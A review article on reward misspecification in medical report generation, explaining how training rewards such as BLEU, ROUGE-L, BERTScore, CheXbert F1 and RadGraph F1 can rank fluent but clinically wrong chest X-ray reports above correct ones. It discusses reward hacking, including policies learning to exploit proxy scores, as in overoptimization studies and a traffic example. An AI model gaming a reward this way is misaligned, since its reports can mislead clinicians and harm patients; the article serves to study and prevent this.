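# Reward misspecification in medical report generation: when scores favour fluent wording over correct findings

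## How report generators are trained and scored

In medical report generation, a computer program writes the report that a clinician would normally write about a scan or a tissue sample. Most of the research concerns chest X-rays, the subject of 82 of the roughly 100 papers reviewed in *A Survey of Deep Learning-Based Radiology Report Generation Using Multimodal Data* (Wang, Figueredo and colleagues, 2024). To evaluate a program, developers compare each report it writes with the reference report, which a clinician wrote for the same case. Radiologists don't have time to make thousands of these comparisons, so developers usually rely on a proxy score, a number calculated automatically and used in place of a clinician's judgement. Many developers now also train their programs to raise such a score, which then serves as the reward.

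For example, an X-ray might show a little fluid between the left lung and the chest wall (a pleural effusion). The three texts in this example are invented.

- Reference report: "The heart size is normal. There is a small left pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax."
- Report A: "The heart size is normal. There is no pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax."
- Report B: "Little fluid around left lung. Heart not big. Pneumothorax not seen."

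(A pneumothorax is air in the same space.) Report A reads like a radiologist's work but wrongly rules out the only abnormality on the film. Report B is clumsily worded but entirely correct. A clinician would want B to score higher, since a doctor who relied on A would have no reason to look for the cause of the fluid. But a score that counts shared words puts A far ahead, because 13 of A's 14 words also occur in the reference report, compared with 3 of B's 11, counting a repeated word only as often as it appears in the reference.

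### Learning to imitate reports

A typical report generator has two parts, as Mamdouh, Attia and colleagues (2025) describe in *Advancements in Radiology Report Generation*. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a language model turns those numbers into text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Much of the data used to train and score report generators comes from two public collections. MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies of patients at a Boston hospital (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*). IU-Xray, from Indiana, holds 7,470 images and 3,955 reports, and some developers use it only to test models trained on other data.

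Training starts with imitation. The program receives an image and the opening words of its reference report, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, write out the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces:

loss = −Σ log p(token i | image, instruction, earlier tokens)

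The training loss is a sum with one equally weighted term for each token of the reference report. If the program gave the correct token a probability of 0.1, that token adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, whether it is "small" in "small left pleural effusion" or "film" where the program expected "radiograph". The word "no" has the same weight as "the", even though it can reverse a diagnosis.

The problem is worse when a finding is rare. Suppose the encoder cannot tell 100 training images apart, and 90 of their reports say "no pleural effusion". The loss is lowest when the program gives "no" a probability of 0.9, so a program that always picks the most likely token writes "no" for all 100, including the ten patients with fluid. The loss is a valid way to estimate probabilities, and with a sharper encoder it would lead to the right word, but it gives no extra weight to getting those ten cases right.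 In *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) likewise criticise imitation training in general for favouring common terms and sentence structures and tending to pass over rare findings such as a tumour or a fracture.

There is some direct evidence that weighting all tokens equally makes reports less accurate. Weers, Rueckert and Menten (2026), in *Weighting What Matters*, trained a program to write reports on retinal scans and multiplied the loss on 56 clinical keywords by a factor of 2 to 6. They measured how accurately the reports gave the stage of macular degeneration, an eye disease, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls both when a report misses a condition and when it wrongly asserts one. With all the training data, the weighting raised F1 from 0.481 to 0.573. With a tenth of the data, the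 weighted version reached 0.490, slightly above the unweighted version trained on everything. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the test set held only 86 reports and the weighting did not improve a second measure at the smallest data size. Plain token-level loss is still in use. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026), for example, combines it with a separate loss for disease classification.

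### Training on a reward

Some developers add a second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the program, now called the policy, writes whole reports of its own and a reward function scores each one. The reward can be any function that returns a number for a report, so it need not reflect whether the report is clinically correct.

The method most common in recent work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each image the policy samples a group of reports (Gundersen and colleagues used eight). Each report i receives a reward R_i, and the algorithm converts the rewards into advantages:

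A_i = (R_i − mean) / std

The mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. For example, four reports on the X-ray above might receive rewards with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224. These rewards are invented to resemble a score of shared wording.

| Sampled report | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report A, fluent, denies the effusion | 0.8 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
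| Fluent, "possible small effusion" | 0.6 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| Stilted, mentions the effusion | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| Report B, clumsy and correct | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

The algorithm then makes the tokens of reports with positive advantages more likely and those of the other reports less likely. It caps how much any one update can change the policy. In this group, the update makes the policy more likely to deny the effusion. As Lu and colleagues point out, all the tokens in a report share the same advantage, so the false "no" in report A is reinforced as much as the correct "normal".

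Dividing by the standard deviation means that rewards of 0.53, 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50 would produce the same four advantages as the rewards in the table. A difference of a hundredth, which may be noise in the score, can therefore move the policy as much as a difference between a correct report and a dangerous one. The advantages depend on the order and relative spacing of the scores within a group, not on their absolute level.

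GRPO also penalises the policy for moving away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. It measures the difference between the two models' probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and subtracts a multiple of this from the quantity it maximises. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the term as q − log q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for a piece of text divided by the policy's. If training has made some text ten times likelier, q is 0.1 and the term is about 1.4. Gundersen and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.01, which would make the penalty 0.014, small beside advantages of around 1. The penalty discourages a move towards correct but unusual wording as much as a move towards wording that exploits the reward, and it pulls the policy back towards a model that already favours stock sentences because it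 was trained by imitation.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model without a reward model or a sampling loop. DPO uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and trains the model to raise the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the KL constraint is implicit because the loss already compares the model with a reference model.

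### Misspecification and exploitation

A reward is misspecified when it ranks reports differently from the true objective, which here is a clinically correct and useful report. A word-counting score, for example, misranks reports A and B. Exploitation occurs when, during training, the policy's reward rises while the true objective stalls or falls. Misspecification does not guarantee exploitation, because the policy may rarely or never encounter the reports that the reward and the true objective rank differently.

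The formal version dates from 2022. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is the average reward a policy earns. Two policies that differ only in writing B or A for our X-ray satisfy this. Their own illustration is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, and ignores the kitchen, can never rank a worse policy above a better one. A proxy that rewards only the attic can, because it puts cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms. In the same way, a score that checks one finding will rank a report that gets this finding right and misses two others above a report with the opposite record.

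Skalse and colleagues also proved that no useful proxy is safe in this sense when all stochastic policies are allowed. A proxy is then safe only if it ranks every policy in the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that this condition is so strict that nearly every reward fails it. It instead considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a starting policy, and defines hacking as the case where the policy that scores best on the proxy earns less true reward than the starting policy. This test is more practical for report generation because it checks whether the reports got worse after the reward stage. It is also more lenient than the definition of exploitation used here, which includes cases where the reward rises but the quality of the reports stays the same.

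Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine deliberately faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, including road traffic and insulin dosing, and trained policies of increasing size on them. True reward fell in five of the nine cases. In one traffic task, the aim was short commutes but the reward was average speed. Small models learned to merge cars onto the highway, while larger ones learned to hold them on the ramp indefinitely, which kept highway traffic fast but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. The faulty reward was strongly correlated with the true reward in most of the tasks, but this did not prevent the damage. This matters for medical scores because their designers often justify them by their correlation with radiologists' ratings.

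Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the course of the decline for language models. Human judgements in the necessary numbers were too expensive, so they let one large reward model stand in for the humans and called it the gold model. Its preferences served to train smaller proxy models, and they then optimised policies against the proxies while recording the gold score. The gold score rose and later fell as the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement learning they fitted the curve

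R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = exp(α/β − 1). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d ≈ 2.7 and is back where it started at d ≈ 7.4. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data did better.

In these experiments, the KL penalty made the gold score level off earlier, much as early stopping would have, but did not improve the gold score at a given KL distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it uses no separate reward model, and fits the same form of curve to its results.

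*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates the safe distance to the amount of preference data. In its model, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, so K should grow only with the logarithm of M. This advice suits rewards learned from preferences, but many scores for medical reports are fixed formulas, which more comparisons cannot improve.

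### Where the mismatch comes from

A score can disagree with a clinician's judgement because it measures the wrong property. *RadSight* (2026) criticises scores of shared wording, such as BLEU and ROUGE, for treating all tokens alike. They therefore miss that "no evidence of" negates a finding, and they mark down "heart enlargement" where the reference uses the medical term, "cardiomegaly". The reward in *DobicVLM* (2026) also measures form. It gives 0.30 for the correct section headings, up to 0.30 for mentioning the anatomical terms on a checklist, 0.05 for acceptable length and up to 0.35 for wording shared with the reference's conclusion. A report can thus earn 0.65 out of 1 from the first three components, none of which checks what is wrong with the patient. For example, "The lung fields are clear" earns the same checklist credit as a sentence reporting a mass in the lung fields.

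Other scores measure the findings, but they rely on error-prone software to extract them from the text. The usual choices are CheXbert, which labels 14 conditions in a chest X-ray report, and RadGraph, which extracts findings and the relations between them. A language model that grades reports can make the same kind of mistake. If the software fails to recognise "fluid around left lung" as an effusion, report B loses credit for a finding it stated. The effect of such errors depends heavily on whether they are random. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting for a high proxy score then partly selects for noise, but the expected true reward still rises with the proxy. If the errors are systematic, that rise is not guaranteed. When the extractor reliably credits one phrase and reliably misses another, a policy that samples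 many reports per image can learn to use the credited phrase.

A mismatch remains even with a perfect extractor, because the reference report is incomplete or contains things the image cannot show. Radiologists write with earlier scans at hand. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024) gives an average of 3.5 studies per patient in MIMIC-CXR, and the dataset's reports contain words such as "again" and "decrease", which, as Wang and colleagues note, no program can infer from a single image. A reward based on such a report favours a policy that guesses at a history it was not given. Follow-up reports are also often shorter and cover only what is new or changed. If a program correctly describes an old, stable abnormality, the description may therefore be counted as a false finding because the radiologist saw no need to mention it again.

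## Scores based on shared wording

Most developers still begin by comparing the words of a generated report with those of the reference report. Of the roughly 100 papers that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 90 used BLEU, 81 used ROUGE-L, 63 used METEOR and 41 used CIDEr. These scores come from machine translation, summarisation and image captioning, where a text with most of the right words is usually close to correct. This is less reliable in radiology, as report A in the earlier example showed.

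### BLEU and ROUGE-L

BLEU measures how much of the generated report also occurs in the reference. It works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The precision p_n is the share of the generated report's n-grams that the reference also contains, and a repeated n-gram counts only as often as it appears in the reference. BLEU-N combines the precisions for lengths 1 to N:

BLEU-N = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

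BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 when the generated report is at least as long as the reference and exp(1 − r/c) when it is shorter, where r and c are the word counts of the reference and the generated report. Without this penalty, a program could reach full precision by writing only the two or three words most likely to match the reference.

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both reports in the same order, with or without other words in between. If this series has L words, precision is L/c, recall is L/r, and their F1 simplifies to

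ROUGE-L = 2L / (c + r)

Some implementations give recall more weight than precision.

Suppose the reference is "there is a small left pleural effusion". The table gives the scores of five possible sentences, calculated with these formulas.

| Generated sentence | Clinical error | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| there is a small right pleural effusion | wrong side | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
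| there is a large left pleural effusion | wrong size | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| there is no left pleural effusion | denies the effusion | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| small left pleural effusion | none | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| minor fluid in the left pleural space | none | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.29 |

All three wrong sentences score higher than both correct ones on every metric. The denial shares five of its six words with the reference, so p_1 is 5/6. It is one word shorter than the reference, so the brevity penalty is exp(1 − 7/6), or about 0.85, and BLEU-1 is about 0.71. The five shared words are in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 10/13, or 0.77. "Minor fluid in the left pleural space" shares only "left" and "pleural" with the reference, which gives 2/7 on both BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L. "Small left pleural effusion" has perfect precision, but the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU-1 from 1 to 0.47.

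METEOR penalises paraphrase less. *RaTEScore* (2024) describes it as combining precision and recall for single words, accepting synonyms from WordNet, a general English dictionary database, and subtracting a penalty when the matching words are scattered. CIDEr also compares n-grams, but it gives more weight to those that are rare across the whole collection of reports. A phrase like "no pleural effusion", which occurs in thousands of reports, therefore adds little to the score, which should reduce the advantage of stock sentences. But rarity is a poor guide to clinical importance, because an unusual turn of phrase can be as rare as an unusual disease, and the word "no" by itself has almost no weight because nearly every report contains it. In *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019), a model trained only to raise CIDEr had the best wording scores but was not significantly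 better clinically than declaring every patient free of disease.

### Similar wording, different meaning

In *X-ray Made Simple*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2024) scored two sets of sentence pairs from chest X-ray reports. Pairs with similar wording but different meanings scored 0.644 on BLEU-1, 0.312 on BLEU-4 and 0.581 on ROUGE-L, while pairs with the same meaning but different wording scored 0.192, 0.066 and 0.341. METEOR, which also matches synonyms, still gave the pairs that differed in meaning a higher score, 0.627 compared with 0.386.

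One of their examples compares "There is a definite focal consolidation, no pneumothorax is appreciated" with "There is no focal consolidation, effusion, or pneumothorax". A consolidation is an area of lung filled with fluid or pus, often a sign of pneumonia. The sentences disagree about the consolidation, but their BLEU-1 score is above 0.6. The word "no" counts as a match even though it rules out consolidation only in the second sentence.

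Zhao and colleagues built the pairs to have these properties, which partly explains the size of the gap. Their test shows that the scores can rank such pairs in the wrong order, but not how often a trained program writes such sentences.

They then had GPT-4o translate the sentences into everyday language for lay readers and repeated the test. This reversed the ranking, so that pairs that agreed in meaning had a higher BLEU-1 (0.381) than pairs that did not (0.314). Much of the problem seems to come from the fixed phrasing of radiology reports, in which a normal and an abnormal sentence often differ in only one or two words.

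### BERTScore

BERTScore was meant to fix the problem with paraphrases. A pretrained language model such as BERT turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. BERTScore then pairs each token of the generated report with the most similar token of the reference, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings:

precision = (1/c) Σ_i max_j cos(g_i, t_j)

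Here g_i is the embedding of token i in the generated report, t_j is the embedding of token j in the reference, and c is the number of tokens in the generated report. Recall is the same average taken over the reference's tokens, and the final score is usually the F1 of precision and recall.

BERTScore can give "cardiomegaly" partial credit against "enlarged heart", but it averages over tokens, usually with equal weights, so one wrong word has little effect. Suppose a generated report says "there is no left pleural effusion" when the reference says there is one. With invented similarities of 0.95 for the five shared words and 0.5 for "no", the precision is 0.875. A correct paraphrase would score higher only if its words had an average similarity above 0.875.

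Getting the side or size of a finding wrong may lower the score even less. Words such as "left" and "right", or "small" and "large", occur in nearly the same contexts, so a language model tends to give them similar embeddings.

*LLM-RadJudge* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives examples, using whole reports, of BERTScore making the same mistake as BLEU. The paper takes one normal and one abnormal reference report, and compares each with an equivalent report that is worded differently and with two similarly worded reports that contain errors.

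| Reference report | Generated report | BLEU-2 | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal chest | Same content, reworded | 0.472 | 0.728 |
| Normal chest | Invents a consolidation, an effusion, a pneumothorax and a rib fracture | 0.778 | 0.886 |
| Normal chest | Invents free air under the diaphragm | 0.717 | 0.903 |
| Enlarged heart, several opacities, old rib fractures | Same content, reworded | 0.114 | 0.486 |
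| Enlarged heart, several opacities, old rib fractures | Describes single instead of multiple opacities | 0.850 | 0.869 |
| Enlarged heart, several opacities, old rib fractures | Gets the size of the mediastinum and the change in the rib fractures wrong | 0.634 | 0.794 |

In both groups, the only clinically equivalent report ranked last. For the normal chest, BERTScore gave its highest score to a report of free air under the diaphragm, which can mean a perforated bowel and send a patient to surgery. Much of the error in the version with four invented findings came from deleting "no" at the start of a sentence and leaving the rest almost unchanged. The six reports were written to illustrate a point, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do suggest that contextual embeddings fail to protect against negation errors even when a report contains several.

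BERTScore values are also hard to compare between papers. *RadEval* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier studies used different language models, numbers of layers and rescaling, so the same pair of reports can receive different scores. BLEU scores are hard to compare for a simpler reason. According to *Interactive and Explainable Region-guided Radiology Report Generation* (2023), some developers convert the reference reports to lower case before scoring, which by itself raises BLEU significantly.

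### Why stock sentences pay

About 76% of the sentences in a typical report describe something normal, according to *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics* (2020). A program that has learned the usual sentences for normal findings can therefore match most of a reference report without using the image.

For example, suppose a reference report has four sentences of seven words each. Three are routine normal sentences, which the program reproduces exactly, and the fourth is "there is a small left pleural effusion". The program has three options for the fourth sentence:

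- If it writes "there is no left pleural effusion", the whole report gets a BLEU-1 of 0.93.
- If it writes "minor fluid in the left pleural space", the report gets 0.82.
- If it leaves the sentence out, the report gets 0.72.

The report that denies the effusion scores highest. The one that omits it scores lowest because the brevity penalty applies to the missing words, although an explicit denial would probably mislead a doctor more than silence would. Averaging over thousands of reports does not remove this bias, because it has the same direction in every report with an unusual finding.

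Researchers can measure the effect by scoring a method that ignores the image. The 2020 paper gave every patient in IU-Xray the same normal report, which scored 0.455 on BLEU-1, 0.165 on BLEU-4 and 0.357 on ROUGE-L. Its AUC for separating patients with a disease from those without it was 0.500, equal to chance.

*RL-ACRGNet* (Meena, Agarwal and Arya, 2026) lists scores for seven earlier trained models on the same collection. They range from 0.429 to 0.525 on BLEU-1, from 0.151 to 0.185 on BLEU-4 and from 0.377 to 0.426 on ROUGE-L. The constant report scores within these ranges on BLEU and slightly below the range on ROUGE-L. The comparison is rough, because the test patients and the text processing may differ. The 2020 paper also constructs a report with two false sentences that still scores 0.56 on BLEU and 0.676 on ROUGE-L.

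Others found similar results with different baselines. Boag, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Baselines for Chest X-Ray Report Generation*, had already compared simple methods with neural ones and questioned whether BLEU and CIDEr suit a field where correctness matters so much. Babar, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2021), in *Encoder-decoder models for chest X-ray report generation*, compared a model that never receives the image with Show, Attend and Tell, a popular image-captioning model. The model without the image scored higher on BLEU-4 and METEOR, and its diagnostic accuracy on IU-Xray was also higher, at 0.91 against 0.877.

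Babar and colleagues shuffled the reports generated by Show, Attend and Tell so that patients received reports written for other patients. Accuracy was then 0.862, not significantly lower than before. This makes it doubtful that the model got much diagnostic information from the images. Accuracy can also be misleading, because when most patients are healthy, a method that calls nearly everyone healthy can score high.

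Retrieved reports can also score well. *X-TRA* (2023) found an existing report for each new MIMIC-CXR image and used it unchanged, and these reports scored higher on METEOR and ROUGE than most of the dedicated generators in its comparison. This is weaker evidence against these scores than a constant report scoring well, because the retriever was trained to find images with the same disease labels. But a retrieved report describes another patient, so it may give the wrong side, size or location even when the disease is right.

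All of these baselines except *X-TRA* date from 2021 or earlier, and report generators have improved since. The best recent evidence is *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten chest X-ray models with a fixed normal report. It used a language model to match the findings in each generated report to those in the reference and count the clinically significant errors. On IU-Xray, the fixed report had a ROUGE-L of 0.264 and 0.381 errors per report. CheXOne, a trained model, had a better ROUGE-L (0.328) but more errors (0.436). Even the best model made 0.37 errors per report, barely fewer than the fixed report.

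Models compare better with the fixed report on MIMIC-CXR, where patients are sicker and a normal report misses more. The fixed report had 2.53 significant errors there, and three of the ten models did significantly better, the best with 2.08. Across three chest X-ray collections, however, models beat the fixed report in only 6 of 30 comparisons. So the better models do get useful information from the images, but a developer who looked only at ROUGE-L on IU-Xray could have picked a model that makes more mistakes than the fixed report.

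Some evidence also suggests that imitation training pushes models towards the typical report. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 professional reports and compared the reports it wrote for different patients. Those reports had an average cosine similarity of 0.893, compared with 0.802 for reports from a model trained on the same number of lay-language reports. They suspect that the first model had learned to copy the dominant, mostly normal kind of report. BLEU and ROUGE-L would do little to expose this because they favour such reports.

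### Claims of clinical accuracy in recent papers

Many developers know about these problems. *DiffVP* (2026), a paper on CT reports, states that reports with opposite diagnostic meanings may get similar wording scores, so it adds a second test in which a classifier looks for 18 abnormalities in both the generated and the reference report. The survey counted 90 papers that used BLEU, but not necessarily all of them relied on it alone.

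Some still rely on wording scores alone, including *RL-ACRGNet*, published in June 2026. Its reward combines the similarity between embeddings of the image and the generated report with a weighted sum of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR. METEOR has the largest weight in that sum, 0.3. Meena and colleagues write that this reward lets the model optimise directly "for clinical accuracy and report diversity".

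Their evidence for this is mainly the same scores. The reinforcement learning stage raised BLEU-1 from 0.326 to 0.589 on IU-Xray and from 0.247 to 0.395 on MIMIC-CXR. Both the main results and the ablation study (which adds the model's components one at a time) give only BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. No table shows whether the model found more effusions or invented fewer. Gains this large could partly reflect better diagnoses, but a model that had learned to write more typical reports would also score higher, and there is no held-out score to distinguish the two.

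The ablation results are mixed even on BLEU. Adding an attention mechanism raised BLEU-1 slightly on IU-Xray, from 0.589 to 0.592, but lowered BLEU-4 from 0.287 to 0.276. Meena and colleagues nonetheless conclude that the additional components make the reports more accurate. At the end of the paper, they concede that they analysed the reports with conventional language measures, and they suggest that future work put more emphasis on clinical relevance.

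They also print two sample reports as evidence that the model captures clinically relevant details. In one, the reference report describes a markedly enlarged heart, a double contour along its right border and a widened angle where the windpipe divides. The generated report begins with clear lungs and no consolidation, neither of which the reference mentions. It then describes a heart that appears enlarged at the right border, but omits the windpipe finding and the severity of the enlargement.

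## Scores based on extracted findings

A finding score compares the findings in two reports instead of their wording. Software reduces each report to a structured list, and a formula then measures how closely the two lists agree. Even if the software parses every sentence correctly, the list may have no field for an important detail.

### CheXpert and CheXbert F1

The shortest list in common use has 14 labels and comes from *CheXpert* (2019), a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays. Twelve are abnormalities, such as pneumothorax, pneumonia, fracture and pleural effusion. The other two are "no finding" and "support devices", which covers tubes, lines and pacemakers.

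The original CheXpert labeller is rule-based. It searches the report for phrases from a list that radiologists compiled and marks each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, as *Image Embedding and Model Ensembling for Automated Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2021) describes. If the report doesn't mention a finding, the label for that finding stays blank.

CheXbert assigns the same labels with a language model. Smit, Jain and colleagues (2020) first trained the model to copy the rule-based labeller, then fine-tuned it on a smaller set of radiologists' labels. They enlarged that set by translating the reports into German and back, which produced new phrasings. CheXbert recognises a "mildly enlarged heart" as cardiomegaly, which the rules missed.

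Developers usually compute the score from the positive labels alone. A label that is positive in both reports is a true positive (TP). One that is positive only in the generated report is a false positive (FP), and one that is positive only in the reference is a false negative (FN).

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Suppose the reference report describes a "small left apical pneumothorax" (apical: at the top of the lung) and the generated report describes a "large right tension pneumothorax". Both reports get one positive label, for pneumothorax, so TP is 1, FP and FN are 0, and F1 is a perfect 1. The first may need only observation, but the second is an emergency in which trapped air presses on the heart. A doctor who believed the generated report might put a needle into the wrong side of the chest.

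F1 is also undefined (0/0) when the patient is normal and neither report has a positive label, so the developer has to choose a value. This matters little in an average over a test set, but a reward has to score each report separately. If the developer chooses 0, a correct normal report gets no reward. Counting "no finding" as a positive label avoids the problem, although CheXbert assigns that label less reliably than most others.

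Macro F1 and micro F1 are two ways to average over a whole test set. Macro F1 is the mean of the labels' separate F1 scores, while micro F1 adds up the counts for all labels before applying the formula. The two diverge when a program does badly on rare findings. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients have an effusion and 40 have a fracture, close to the rates in the Stanford reports used to train CheXbert. A program finds 320 of the effusions, wrongly reports another 80 and never mentions a fracture.

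| | Effusion F1 | Fracture F1 | Macro F1 | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never mentions a fracture | 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Finds half of the fractures | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

A model that learns to find half of the fractures, with no false alarms, nearly doubles its macro F1 but gains only 0.03 in micro F1. But macro F1 is noisier, because a few patients can determine the score for a rare label.

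Many papers report F1 for only five labels: atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), cardiomegaly, consolidation, oedema and pleural effusion. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* notes that studies also differ in which labeller they use and how they average the scores. These choices can change F1 considerably. In *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022) report a CheXbert F1 of 62.2% for one model on the five labels, but 56.0% when they include all the abnormalities.

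### RadGraph F1

RadGraph captures much more of the report. In *RadGraph*, Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) had radiologists annotate 500 chest X-ray reports and trained a model to annotate reports in the same way. The model picks out words or short phrases, called entities, and labels each as anatomy, observation definitely present, observation uncertain, or observation definitely absent. It then links entities with three kinds of relation, "modify", "located at" and "suggestive of".

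Take the two-sentence reference report "There is a small left apical pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion." Under these rules, a reasonable annotation is:

| Entity | Type | Outgoing relation |
|---|---|---|
| small | observation, present | modifies "pneumothorax" |
| left | anatomy | modifies "apical" |
| apical | anatomy | none |
| pneumothorax | observation, present | located at "apical" |
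| pleural | anatomy | none |
| effusion | observation, absent | located at "pleural" |

Delbrouck and colleagues defined three versions of the score. Each converts both graphs into sets and calculates the F1 of their overlap:

- The entity version compares each entity's words and type.
- The partial version also compares whether the entity has an outgoing relation.
- The complete version compares the kind of relation and the entity it leads to.

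Suppose the generated report has "large" where the reference has "small" and is otherwise identical. Five of the six elements in each set match, so precision and recall are both 5/6, and F1 is 0.83 in all three versions.

*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* describes another common version, which averages separate F1 scores for entities and relations. In this example, three of the four relations match, so the relation F1 is 0.75 and the average is 0.79. A paper that reports "RadGraph F1" without naming the version is therefore hard to compare with others.

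### Comparison with wording scores

The next table shows the same calculations for seven generated reports. It omits the partial version because that version equals the entity version in every row.

| Generated report | Clinical error | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph, entities | RadGraph, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Left apical pneumothorax, small. No pleural effusion." | none | 0.63 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
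| "tiny" instead of "small" | none | 0.92 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "large" instead of "small" | wrong size | 0.92 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "right" instead of "left" | wrong side | 0.92 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "basal" instead of "apical" | wrong location | 0.92 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| "There is no pleural effusion." | omits the pneumothorax | 0.59 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "There is no pneumothorax. There is no pleural effusion." | denies the pneumothorax | 0.76 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

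Finding scores clearly do better on the most serious error than ROUGE-L, which ranks the denial above the correct but reworded report in the first row. Both finding scores give the reworded report full marks and the denial the lowest mark, though under CheXbert F1 the denial ties for lowest.

Scores based on extracted findings also give less credit for stock sentences. The fixed normal report that did well on BLEU has no true positives for any abnormality, so its CheXbert F1 is 0 for every disease label. RadGraph F1 still gives some credit for routine statements, because "no pleural effusion" adds matching entities just as an abnormal finding would. In the reports used to train RadGraph's extractor, 43% of the entities were anatomy and 11% were absent observations.

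RadGraph F1 also handles synonyms poorly. Entities have to match word for word, so replacing "small" with the correct synonym "tiny" lowers the score as much as replacing it with "large". The complete version does penalise a wrong location more heavily, because changing "apical" also breaks the two relations that lead to it. Delbrouck and colleagues suspect that this version is too strict to be the best reward, because it gives no credit for a partly correct relation.

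All three versions, even the complete one, can give a perfect score to a report that puts a finding on the wrong side. Suppose the reference is "There is an opacity in the right lung. The left lung is clear." and the generated report swaps "right" and "left". In both reports, "right" and "left" modify "lung", and "opacity" and "clear" are located at "lung". The sets identify an entity by its words, so they do not distinguish one lung from the other.

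### RaTEScore

*RaTEScore* addresses the synonym problem by comparing embeddings of entities. Its extractor sorts entities into five types: anatomy, abnormality, disease, non-abnormality and non-disease. The last two are for findings the report rules out. An encoder trained on medical terms and their definitions then turns each entity's name into an embedding.

For each entity j in one report, the method finds the entity in the other report with the most similar name. It combines these matches into a weighted average:

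S = Σ_j W_j · sim_j / Σ_j W_j

Here sim_j is the cosine similarity of the two names, multiplied by a penalty p if their types differ, and W_j is a weight that depends on the two types. The method calculates S in both directions, much like precision and recall, and takes the harmonic mean of the two values. Its developers searched for the weights and the penalty that best reproduced radiologists' ratings.

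The weights are meant to make abnormalities count for more than normal findings. In the example above, the reference has a pneumothorax and no effusion, and the stock report denies both. Assume that the extractor returns only these two findings, and that p is 0.4. The effusion matches fully, while the pneumothorax has the right name but the wrong type, so its similarity is 0.4. With equal weights, the score is 0.70. If a match between two normal findings has a weight of 0.2 and the other match a weight of 1, the score falls to 0.50. (The penalty and weights are invented.)

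So a denial can still earn partial credit, depending on the fitted penalty. The formula also contains no relations, so it cannot check which size or side belongs to which finding unless the extractor keeps them together in one entity.

### RadCliQ

RadCliQ combines four existing scores into an estimate of the number of errors a radiologist would find:

RadCliQ = b0 + b1·BLEU + b2·BERTScore + b3·CheXbert similarity + b4·RadGraph F1

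Its designers fitted the coefficients by linear regression to ReXVal, a dataset of radiologists' error counts for 200 reports. The score estimates the number of errors, so lower is better, and a developer has to reverse its sign to use it as a reward.

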